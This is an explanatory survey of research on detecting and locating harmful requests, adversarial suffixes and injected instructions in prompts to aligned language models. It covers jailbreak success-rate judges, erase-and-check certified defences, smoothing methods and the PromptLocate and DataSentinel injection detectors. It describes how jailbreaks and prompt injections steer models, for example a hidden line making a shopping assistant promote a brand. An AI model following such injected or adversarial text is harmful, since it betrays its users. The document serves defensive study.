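# Locating harmful content and adversarial text in prompts to aligned language models

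## Harmful requests, adversarial text and what it means to locate them

In research on the safety of language models, localisation means finding the part of a prompt that causes trouble. A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, which is called the prompt. Developers train the models behind chatbots to refuse some requests, but certain prompts get around that training. If someone knows which sentence in a thirty-page document is suspicious, they can cut that sentence instead of having to accept or reject the whole document. However, "the part that causes trouble" can mean different things, and a method designed to find one of them can be bad at finding another.

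### Prompts, tokens and refusals

Models process text as tokens, which can be characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough figure of four characters per token in English, or about 75 words per 100 tokens. Capital letters or a leading space can change how a word splits into tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It uses the sequence of embeddings to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and repeats the process.

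The prompt usually contains more than the user typed. An application's developer puts instructions first (the system prompt), the application may add web pages or documents, and formatting tokens mark where each message begins and who sent it. The model receives all of this as one sequence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces many of the security problems of language models to the fact that instructions and data share a channel, so an attacker who controls some of the data can insert instructions into it.

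An aligned model is one that its developer has trained, after the initial training on large amounts of text, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Typically the developer trains it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes the resulting behaviour as having two peaks, since the model tends either to refuse or to comply, with little in between. The paper also points out that the training leaves gaps because it uses a finite set of examples, while the range of possible prompts has no practical limit.

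Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of such a gap from OpenAI's o3. Two prompts asked for the same technical facts about setting off a pyrotechnic material. The model fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the other, which sounded slightly more like a plan. Their remedy was to reward the model for what it writes instead of for sorting prompts correctly. Each training answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. An unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still get a substantial one. OpenAI built this into GPT-5, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from bare refusals to safe and informative answers.

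### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get an aligned model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, and use *direct* prompt injection for users' attempts to override the system prompt.) The hidden instructions need not request anything harmful. For example, a line telling a shopping assistant to recommend one brand of kettle is a prompt injection, but it contains nothing that a classifier for violence or crime is meant to flag.

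Both attacks may rely on adversarial text, which is words or tokens added or changed to alter the model's behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Zou and colleagues showed that automatically found strings, often placed at the end of the prompt, could make aligned models comply with harmful requests.

### Three things to locate

The harmful request in a prompt, the adversarial text and the word that most affects the model's response can all be in different places. In a three-sentence prompt, for example, the first sentence might say that the writer has just moved house and will have no internet until Monday. The second asks, "How can I get into my neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password?", which *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example of a harmful prompt. The third is filler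 that an attacker has appended, and with it the model answers instead of refusing. If a tester then deletes one word at a time, the response might change most when "Monday" is removed, although that word is in neither the harmful request nor the attacker's text.

This example is invented, and in a real prompt two or all three of these places may well coincide. But identifying each one takes a different kind of evidence. People can judge whether a sentence asks for something harmful from its meaning, without running any model. Whether an attacker added a sentence depends on how the prompt was written, and a researcher who built the test prompts has a record of that. Measuring sensitivity requires an experiment on a particular model, and the result may differ for another model.

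There is some evidence that the distinction between influential text and injected text matters in practice. *PromptLocate* (2025) presents a method that finds injected text by splitting a document into segments and running a specially adapted detector on each. In tests on eleven datasets, it did significantly better than attribution methods, which score each part of the input by how much it contributes to the output. If the most influential words were always the ones the attacker had added, attribution should have been hard to beat. In a more extreme case, Saglam and Kalogerias shifted the embeddings of a prompt's tokens so slightly that every one still decoded to the original token. Responses that had been harmful became safe, although no text had been added.

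Other results suggest overlap. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced typos, synonyms and stray sentences into the instructions for ordinary tasks such as translation and arithmetic. When the answers went wrong, the models' attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others, had shifted towards the altered words. However, these experiments tested accuracy and did not involve refusals.

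### Scoring harmfulness

A harmfulness score is a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be harmful. Most classifiers score each category of harm separately. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its classifier, gives the scores for a frame from a war film on a scale from 0 to 1: about 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and less than 0.003 for each of the other eleven categories, which include harassment, self-harm and illicit advice. Saglam and Kalogerias take the highest category score as the overall score, which here would be 0.86. *AERIC* (2026) does the same with the four categories of ShieldGemma, a guard model (a separate model that checks prompts or responses).

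This rule is meant to count a text as safe only if it scores low in every category, so one mistaken high score is enough to label a harmless text harmful. The scores express the classifier's confidence that the content is present, not how severe it is, so 0.86 does not mean "very violent". Someone also has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as harmful, and OpenAI warns that scores may change as it updates the classifier.

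Classifiers learn from human labels, and the labels for prompts depend on guesses about intent. The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) saw only the raw prompt. They wrote one sentence on what the user seemed to want, then rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. Each annotator was free to interpret the two middle grades, which expressed uncertainty. The four grades were merged into two for training.

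### Why the prompt and the response get different scores

A harmful prompt can receive a polite refusal, and a courteous response with no offensive words can still give instructions for a crime. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore hold that a test for harmful output has to score the response. *GLiGuard* (2026) treats prompts and responses as separate tasks, with five test sets for prompts and four for responses. The judge in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) is instructed to ignore the prompt's harmfulness and rate only the response. Even then, as OpenAI notes, a refusal that discusses the harmful subject can be flagged.

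Mishra and colleagues compared the labels of prompts with the labels of the responses they drew. They put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly available models and collected 41,944 prompt-response pairs. The prompt labels came from the source datasets. A language model labelled the responses, and a sample of its labels were checked against those of two human annotators. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. The outcome also depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

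The headline figure needs two qualifications. First, "malicious" had two meanings in this corpus. It meant a harmful instruction in one source and a prompt injection in two others. By the published counts, injections made up more than four-fifths of the malicious prompts, and many of them may have asked for nothing harmful, so the dataset itself confuses harmful requests with attackers' text. Second, almost all the disagreement between label and response came from the many prompts labelled malicious that the models handled safely. The same counts imply that only some 35 to 60 of the 1,535 harmful responses followed a prompt labelled benign. On these prompts, the label therefore predicted harmful responses poorly but worked fairly well as a screen, because it missed few of them.

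### Attack success rate and its judges

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the harmful response. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. The definition of an attempt varies too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published rates are calculated per harmful request, and a request counts as a success if any of several tries at it succeeds. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 1%, the same attack has a success rate of 1% with one try per request and about 60% with ninety.

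Early studies counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, recounts how researchers moved on to toxicity classifiers, then to language models asked to judge the response, and lately to judges that follow a rubric. One widely used rubric gives a refusal 0 and rates any other response from 1 to 5 on both how specific and how convincing it is. The two ratings are then rescaled and averaged to give a score from 0 to 1.

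The choice among these judges can turn a result upside down. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight known attacks on three small models and applied three judges. For one family of attacks, based on translation, the figures over 150 cases were:

| Judge | Cases counted as successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 144 | 96.0% |
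| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model with a rubric | 4 | 2.7% |

This attack ranked as the strongest of the eight under the first two judges and the weakest under the third, the rubric judge. This is partly because some responses only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help. The researchers found this in 31 of the 50 final responses they checked from one model. The rubric judge is not always the strictest of the three, however. On another attack, it found 56 successes in 150, while the trained classifier found none.

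Nguyen and colleagues also gave one model 50 harmful requests without any attack. None succeeded on a single try under any judge. After a hundred tries at each request, all 50 counted as successes under phrase matching and half did under the rubric judge, while an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the rise is therefore probably real, but a good part of it comes from how the judge scores responses.

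Mu tested six judges against human labels on two sets of responses. The best, JADES, breaks the request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. The second set is the fairer test because the first came from the work that introduced JADES. On the second set, the JailbreakBench benchmark's judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time. Converting the percentages back to counts gives about 85 responses that it marked as successes, compared with 73 that people marked, and only about 55 were the same responses. Its estimate of the overall success rate was nearly right because its errors partly cancelled.

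The judge's errors need not cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rate is 0.46 for the first model (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16) and 0.6 for the second (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3), so a reader would conclude that the first was safer. With the second pair of error rates, a model that never complied would still have a measured success rate of 30%.

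A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. This rate matters more for localisation, because checking a prompt piece by piece means running the detector many times. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one piece in about 40% of harmless fifty-piece prompts.

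## Guarantees that hold wherever adversarial text is placed

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind and size can get past it, whereas a detector that has caught every attack so far may still miss the next one. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023; published at COLM 2024) gives such a proof for harmful prompts with adversarial text added to them. Its method, erase-and-check, works whatever the added text says and, in its most general form, wherever the text is placed. But it has to run a classifier many times on every prompt, which raises the risk of false positives.

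### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

The method needs a safety filter, which can be any classifier that labels a text harmful or safe, and a limit d on how many tokens to erase. When the defender expects adversarial text only at the end of the prompt, the procedure is:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Do the same with the last two tokens erased, then the last three, up to d.
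3. Flag the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose a prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password, and the filter labels it harmful. An attacker adds six tokens, and the filter labels the longer prompt safe. With d set to 10, erase-and-check also tests ten shorter versions, the sixth of which is the original question. The filter labels that version harmful, and one harmful label is enough for erase-and-check to label the whole prompt harmful. This result doesn't depend on what the six tokens are, how the attacker found them or whether the attacker knew about the defence. It holds for any number of added tokens up to d.

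Kumar and colleagues state the result for a whole set of harmful prompts P and any added text α:

E[erase-and-check(P + α)] ≥ E[is-harmful(P)], for every α of at most d tokens

Each function is 1 if it flags the text and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over the prompts (and over the filter's randomness, if it has any). If the filter flags 92% of the original prompts, erase-and-check must therefore flag at least 92% of the attacked ones. A tester can find the certified rate just by running the filter on unmodified harmful prompts.

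The guarantee is strong mainly because a single flagged shortened prompt is enough to reject the original. Randomised smoothing, an older technique from image classification, instead labels many altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could never certify more than d/2 added tokens. It often certifies fewer, because a harmful request with its ending cut off may no longer read as harmful. They can do without the vote because they only guarantee that harmful prompts won't pass as safe. They don't guard against someone making a safe prompt look harmful, because they think no user would want to do that. That assumption is reasonable for jailbreaks, but in a prompt injection the attacker could add one harmful sentence to a web page and get the whole page rejected.

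### At the end, in one block, or scattered

Kumar and colleagues consider added tokens that are all at the end of the prompt, form one block anywhere in it, or are scattered among the original tokens. The proof is the same in all three cases. The method erases each set of tokens that the attacker could have added in turn, so one of the resulting versions must be the original prompt. The number of versions differs enormously between the three cases.

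Take a prompt that is 40 tokens long when it arrives, with d = 3. If the added text can only be at the end, there are three versions to check. If it can be one block anywhere, the method has to erase each of the 40 single tokens, 39 adjacent pairs and 38 runs of three, which makes 117 versions. If the tokens can be scattered, it has to erase every set of one, two or three tokens, and 40 + 780 + 9,880 comes to 10,700. (The filter also runs once on the full prompt in each case.)

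| Where the added tokens may be | Versions for 40 tokens, d = 3 | Growth for n tokens | Largest d tested, Llama 2 filter | Largest d tested, DistilBERT filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 3 | d | 30 | 30 |
| One block anywhere | 117 | n × d | 12 | 30 |
| Scattered | 10,700 | nᵈ | 3 | 6 |

For k separate blocks, the number of versions grows as (n × d)ᵏ. In the scattered case, raising d from 3 to 6 increases the number of versions of the 40-token prompt from 10,700 to about 4.6 million. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens when they wrote the paper, and they included this case to show that the framework could handle one.

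The defender has to choose among these assumptions in advance. Erasing only from the end gives no guarantee against adversarial text at the beginning, and allowing for scattered tokens makes every prompt slower to check. With DistilBERT, a small and fast classifier, the single-block version took about 0.3 seconds per safe prompt at d = 30. The scattered version took 0.32 seconds at d = 2, 4.59 at d = 4 and 28.11 at d = 6. Those prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. A 10,000-token document would need some 200,000 runs for a single block of up to 20 tokens, each on a much longer text. This is a serious limit because localisation would be most useful in long documents.

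The guarantee also covers only detection, not location. When the filter flags a version, the erased tokens only hint at where the adversarial text was, because the filter may flag a version after four of six added tokens are erased, or only after the erasing has removed part of the request itself.

### How good the filter has to be

The certified rate cannot exceed the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues built two filters and tested them on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with their 2023 attack study. The first filter was Llama 2, a general chat model from Meta, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It labelled 92% of the 520 requests harmful. The second was DistilBERT, trained on 400 of the requests, and it labelled all of the other 120 harmful. The certified detection rates are therefore 92% and 100% under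 all three assumptions about where the adversarial text is placed.

To measure the effect on ordinary users, erase-and-check was tested on safe prompts written by ChatGPT. With text erased only from the end and d = 20, it passed 97% of them with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2 passed fewer when the method erased blocks anywhere in the prompt, because there were more versions of each prompt to check. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% at d = 30, wrongly flagging two of the 120 test prompts.

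DistilBERT probably held up so well because of its training. A safe prompt can look harmful when words are missing. For example, "Explain how to kill a process in Linux" becomes "Explain how to kill a" without its last three words. Kumar and colleagues therefore added shortened safe prompts to the training data and labelled them safe. They did not add shortened harmful prompts, which may no longer be harmful. Instead of training Llama 2 this way, they instructed it to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear or too short.

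The certified rate could be much lower than 100% on other kinds of harmful request, though the theorem would still hold. The 120 test requests came from the same dataset as the training requests, AdvBench. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) notes that AdvBench contains many near-repetitions, such as requests about making a bomb, so some test requests may have closely resembled ones the classifier had already seen. The safe prompts were also easy to distinguish from the harmful ones, because they asked about topics like the life of Marie Curie or how solar energy works. A classifier could separate the two sets without being able to tell a harmful chemistry question from a harmless one.

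### Faster versions without the guarantee

The proof depends on checking every shortened version of the prompt. Kumar and colleagues also tried three methods that check fewer, all with DistilBERT as the filter. The first, RandEC, checks a random sample. They attacked the filter with automatically generated endings of up to 20 tokens. Without any erasing, the filter labelled every harmful prompt with a 20-token ending as safe. When RandEC checked 30% of the shortened versions, it caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts, in under 0.03 seconds each. A 30% sample includes the exact original prompt only about 30% of the time, so in most cases the filter must have flagged a version with some adversarial text left over or part of the request missing, and the attack therefore seems to have been fragile, at least in this test.

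GreedyEC erases one token at a time. In each round, it tries removing each token in turn and keeps the removal that most raises the filter's "harmful" score, stopping if that score exceeds the "safe" score. With nine rounds, it detected over 94% of the attacked prompts in under 0.06 seconds each and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts. For a 40-token prompt, nine rounds test 324 candidate removals. The number is the same whether the added tokens are together or scattered, so GreedyEC suits a defender who doesn't know where they are.

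The third version, GradEC, multiplies each token's embedding by a number between 0 and 1. It then uses the filter's gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input) to adjust these numbers to make a "harmful" verdict more likely. After each adjustment, it rounds the numbers to 0 (erase) or 1 (keep) and runs the filter on the remaining tokens. With 100 iterations, it detected 76% of prompts with endings of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.4 seconds each.

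These detection rates come from attacks designed to defeat only the filter, not the erasing step. Without a proof, there is no reason to expect the same rates against an attacker who targets both.

### The dispute over false positives

Later papers tend to describe erase-and-check as effective but too strict. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) says that methods for detecting harmful prompts generally have high false positive rates. In *Token Highlighter*, which scores tokens by their influence on the model's reply, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) say that erase-and-check has this problem and also needs too many runs of the model. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) also lists it among the defences that need a lot of computation and cause long delays.

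Ji and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They used the version that erases from the end, with 20 erasures, and had the protected model itself act as the filter. The prompts were ordinary instructions from two benchmarks: 541 from InstructionFollow, which tests whether a model obeys requirements such as "use only lower case", and 200 from AlpacaEval, which tests how well people would like its answers. The share of instructions that erase-and-check wrongly flagged was:

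| Protected model, also the filter | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 17.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama-2 | 25.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.1% | 4.0% |

The Llama-2 figures are eight or nine times the 3% that Kumar and colleagues found with a Llama 2 filter at the same erase length. Most of these errors occur even without erasing. When Ji and colleagues had each model judge the whole instruction once, with nothing erased, Llama-2 wrongly flagged 20.7% of the InstructionFollow instructions and 25.1% of the AlpacaEval ones. Erasing therefore added about 4.5 and 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 it added less than one point on either benchmark. The two teams' results therefore differ mainly in how often a chat model mistakes a normal request for a harmful one, which depends on the prompts and on how the model is asked to judge them.

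Ji and colleagues also found that the models were less useful with erase-and-check in place. GPT-3.5's score on InstructionFollow fell from 60.8% to 48.1%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 92.7% to 81.8%. They attribute these losses to false positives, which can explain only part of them. Erase-and-check should pass any prompt it does not flag to the model unchanged, so wrongly flagging 3% or 4% of the instructions could lower each score by at most 3 or 4 points, not the 12.7 and 10.9 points observed. Something else in the set-up must have contributed, so the drop in usefulness is weaker evidence against the method than it first appears.

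*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences, reports by contrast that neither erase-and-check nor the other defences substantially raised the refusal rate on 100 harmless requests. Its version of erase-and-check had an erase length of 20 and used Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, as the filter. The result for Vicuna is more informative than the one for Llama-2, because Vicuna refused only 9% of the requests without a defence. Llama-2 already refused more than 60%, which left less room for a defence to raise the rate.

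In the same benchmark, erase-and-check was the most robust of the three defences in the main comparison. Four kinds of attack, all prepared against undefended models, succeeded on 69% to 90% of requests to Vicuna without a defence and on 0% to 24% with erase-and-check. The defence still let through 17% of the attacks that add an automatically generated ending. This is consistent with the theorem if the filter failed to recognise the original request as harmful, or if the ending was longer than 20 tokens by the filter's count.

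A filter can have few false positives because it flags too little, and Llama Guard showed some of that tendency. In the benchmark's comparison of judges on 300 prompts and responses, it wrongly flagged 9.0% of the harmless cases but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. The certificate depends instead on the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter recognises. Still, a defender who picks a lenient filter to keep users happy may also lower the certified rate.

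Better filters would help with both problems. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that existing filters catch many published jailbreaks but still react to word patterns that only resemble harmful content. This is a problem for erase-and-check, because shortening a prompt may leave alarming words without the context that made them harmless.

### Rewording and other gaps in the proof

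The theorem applies only if the attacked prompt contains the original harmful request unchanged and the attacker adds at most d tokens. Erasing tokens cannot recover a request that the attacker has reworded, and erasing up to d tokens cannot fully remove a longer addition, such as those in many role-play jailbreaks. In both cases, the outcome depends on whether the filter recognises the altered text as harmful. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work.

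Ji and colleagues tested erase-and-check on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna, using two attacks that produce readable text. When they prepared the attacks on the undefended model, erase-and-check let through 10% of the requests for one attack and 2% for the other. When they ran the attacks directly against the defended model, those figures rose to 28% and 60%. These results do not contradict the theorem, since neither attack was limited to adding 20 tokens, but they show how much protection can depend on behavior the theorem does not cover.

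Another difficulty is that erase-and-check treats a harmful request as harmful even if the text after it changes what the prompt asks for. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful query into a safe one, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check would still flag that prompt. Most people would probably accept this error, but it means the guarantee covers whether a prompt contains a harmful request, not what the prompt as a whole asks for.

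The proof also does not help with a prompt injection that contains nothing harmful, because the filter has no harmful request to find, no matter how much text it erases.

### Certified defences from 2025 and 2026

Unlike erase-and-check, several later defences cover tokens that the attacker replaces. Replaced tokens are harder to handle because part of the original prompt is gone. Most of these defences return to randomised smoothing, which averages over random versions of the prompt.

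Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete random parts of the prompt. Their guarantee uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that a random selection of tokens avoids all the altered ones. Suppose a detector receives 10 tokens chosen at random from a 40-token prompt and flags the original prompt in 95% of such selections. If an attacker replaces two tokens, a selection avoids both with probability (30/40) × (29/39), or about 56%. In those cases the detector's input is unchanged. Even if the detector fails on all the remaining selections, its flag rate can fall by at most 44 points, to 51%, which is still a majority. With three replaced tokens the rate could fall to 36%, so the guarantee covers at most two replacements.

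The example also shows that keeping fewer tokens makes a selection more likely to avoid the attacker's changes, but leaves less text to judge. Cheng and colleagues retrain the model to cope with the missing text. They also divide the prompt into a fixed structure and a part that the attacker may alter, so the guarantee applies only to changes in the second part. In tests on Llama-3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters. These results were measured against particular attacks, and the proof covers only a limited number of altered tokens.

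Chen and colleagues calculate how large such limits are for detectors built on current methods. Given only the flag rate on the original prompt, they compute the lowest flag rate that any permitted change could produce. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed capacity with the best choice of items. The items are the random versions of the prompt, and the worst case is the set that accounts for the known flag rate while contributing least to the flag rate after the attack. For a detector based on GPT-4o, with random token replacements, the guarantee on AdvBench held for an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. With Llama-3-8B, and changes confined to a padded region at the end, the average was 6.41. Knowing where the attacker can write helps here as well, although the two averages come from different models and are not a clean comparison.

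Other guarantees depend on assumptions about how attacks behave. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, since success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed instead of dropping to zero. It assumes only that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and estimates the decline from data on two known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more believable for those attacks, but a new attack whose success rate declines more slowly would need its own measurements. The smoothing method in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) works with closed models because it needs no access to their internals.

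A third group of certificates uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies text classifiers by deleting tokens at random, at a rate that can vary with the length of the text. Its certificates cover deletions and substitutions as well as added tokens, but edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning, as the paper notes. Inserting the word "not" reverses a text's meaning with one edit, whereas a full paraphrase that preserves the meaning can take dozens.

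Covering more kinds of change also weakens the guarantee for each. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) shows that a certificate for insertions alone, or for deletions alone, can be tighter than one for all edits. It also states that r insertions can turn one text into another exactly when r deletions can turn the second back into the first. Erase-and-check relies on the same fact. If a defender can safely assume that attackers only add text, erase-and-check gives more protection than a general edit-distance certificate.

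## Splitting text into fragments and finding the labelled part

Erase-and-check can show that a prompt contains a harmful request, but it gives only weak evidence of where the adversarial text is. To test whether a method can locate harmful or adversarial text, researchers need texts where the location is already known, either because people marked the harmful parts or because the researchers recorded what they inserted. A method that does well on one kind of data can fail on the other.

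### Words that people marked as toxic

The main example of marking by hand predates today's chatbots. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition to find the words that make an online comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The comments came from Civil Comments, which moderated comments on news sites until it closed in 2017. Earlier raters had judged about 30,000 of these comments to be toxic as a whole. For the competition, up to seven new raters per comment highlighted the parts responsible, choosing for themselves how much to highlight. A character counted as toxic if most of the comment's raters had highlighted it. The final dataset has 10,629 comments.

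To measure agreement, the organisers treated each character as a separate decision and calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters. The average was 0.61 on a first set of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on samples of up to 1,000. They call this agreement moderate, and reasonably high for such a subjective task.

Most of the marked spans are single words, such as "stupid" and "idiot". In the training data, the average span is 13 characters long and the average comment about 205. A system's score on a comment was its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the characters it marked that were toxic) and recall (the share of toxic characters that it marked). The best of 91 teams averaged 70.8% and the median team 67.6%. Simply looking words up in a list of those that often appeared inside marked spans in the training data scored 65.0%, less than six points below the best team.

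Some teams trained a classifier only on whole comments, with no marked spans, and then worked out which words had contributed most to its predictions. The best of these teams scored 59.9%, about 11 points below the winner.

The systems did worst on comments in which the raters had marked nothing. On such a comment, a system scored 1 if it also marked nothing and 0 otherwise, and many systems marked something. The instructions probably contributed, because they told raters to highlight nothing both when a comment was not toxic and when the whole comment should have been marked. An entirely offensive comment can therefore have the same span label as a harmless one.

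### Harm that no single word carries

One comment in the test set reads, "Time to give the opposition weapons and overthrow this jerk," and the marked span is "jerk". This makes sense if the aim is to find rudeness, but deleting the word leaves a call for armed revolt.

Requests to a language model have this problem more often, because people can word them politely. The question about getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password contains no offensive words. The harm comes from combining "get into", "neighbor's" and "without the password". If three raters each marked a different one of these phrases, no character would be marked by a majority, and the question would enter the dataset with no part labelled harmful.

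More recent span labels are more detailed but still mostly describe offensive language. In *AEGIS*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on existing collections of hate speech in English, Chinese and Korean. Each token gets one of five labels: outside any harmful span, or at the beginning or inside of a milder or stronger one. For the English collection, HateXplain, they report an agreement of 0.61 between annotators. This matches the toxic spans figure, but they do not name the statistic, so the two may not be comparable.

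Their detectors reached an F1 of 94% to 97% over all labels. However, more than 99% of the tokens are outside any harmful span, and excluding them lowers the F1 to between 67% and 78%. The system also discards single-token spans because they tend to be noisy. On the competition's comments, that rule could discard many of the correct answers.

Park and colleagues then gave the spans to a language model that rewrote the text to make it less toxic. With the spans, an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.84 to 0.35, and another model's rating of how well the rewrite kept the meaning rose from 1.87 to 3.00 out of 5. That other model rated the reduction in toxicity slightly lower, though, at 4.00 instead of 4.37. In one example, the original was a Chinese sentence that translates as "Disabled people are a burden to society." It contains no insult to remove, so the system changed the claim itself,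 to say that disabled people are a part of society.

*FineHarm*, the dataset in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), labels harmful model responses as a whole, then by sentence, then by word, so each word label has a sentence label behind it. *Paved with True Intents* uses one-sentence summaries instead of marked words. Under its guidelines, annotators were to describe the user's underlying goal and leave out the type of jailbreak or adversarial framing. These summaries work for harm spread over a sentence, but they don't show where the harm is, and they omit the attacker's additions by design.

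### Detecting an injection with a secret string

Tests on injected text need no human labels. *PromptLocate*, released in October 2025, looks for such text in a document that a detector has already flagged. It used *DataSentinel* (2025) as the detector but can work with others.

*DataSentinel* builds on known-answer detection, which relies on a language model's tendency to follow injected instructions. The defender instructs a model to repeat a random secret string and ignore the text that follows, then adds the document. If the model returns the string, the document probably contains nothing that diverts the model. If the string is missing, the detector labels the document as contaminated with injected text.

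An ordinary model used this way misses many contaminated documents and flags many clean ones. *DataSentinel* trains a model for the job by alternating two steps. One searches for contaminated documents that the current detector misses, and the other trains the model to omit the secret string on those documents and repeat it on clean ones. This is a minimax problem, in which training minimises the detector's worst-case error. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that known-answer detection has a structural weakness that such training cannot easily fix.

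Cutting a document into fragments and running the detector on each is the obvious way to locate an injection, but it works badly. In tests with one common attack, *DataSentinel* rarely made a mistake on whole documents but missed 81% of the contaminated fragments. A fragment may contain only half an instruction, or none at all, because an injected prompt often consists of an instruction and some data for it, such as a command to check a sentence for spam followed by the sentence. The data alone contains nothing that would divert the detector's model from its task.

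*PromptLocate* therefore added 500 clean and 500 contaminated fragments to the detector's training data. Each contaminated fragment joined the beginning of a clean text to the beginning of an injected prompt. The tailored detector still missed 63% of contaminated fragments when given them one at a time, so the rest of the method has to compensate for these misses.

### Cutting where neighbouring words differ

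*PromptLocate* first divides the document into sentences and then looks for further cuts within each sentence. It represents every word by its embedding, averaging the embeddings if the word consists of several tokens, and compares each word with the next by cosine similarity:

cos(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁) = (eᵢ · eᵢ₊₁) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁‖)

The value is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the value falls below a threshold, the method cuts the text there. The developers tried five thresholds between −0.4 and 0.4 on 556 test documents set aside for this purpose, and chose 0.

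The embeddings come from the model's first layer, so they do not yet reflect the surrounding text. A low similarity therefore shows that two neighbouring words are unlike each other, which can happen within an ordinary phrase as well as where an attacker's text begins. An unnecessary cut does little damage because the later steps can still mark both halves or neither. A missing cut is worse because it leaves clean and injected text in the same fragment.

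The main measure of success is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the located text and the true injection. If the injection is 20 words long and the method returns those 20 plus five clean ones, precision is 0.8 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. The developers compared three ways of splitting the text, with the injection either at the end of the document or at a random place in it:

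| Fragments | Overlap, injection at the end | Overlap, injection at a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Single words | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Cut by embeddings | 0.97 | 0.92 |

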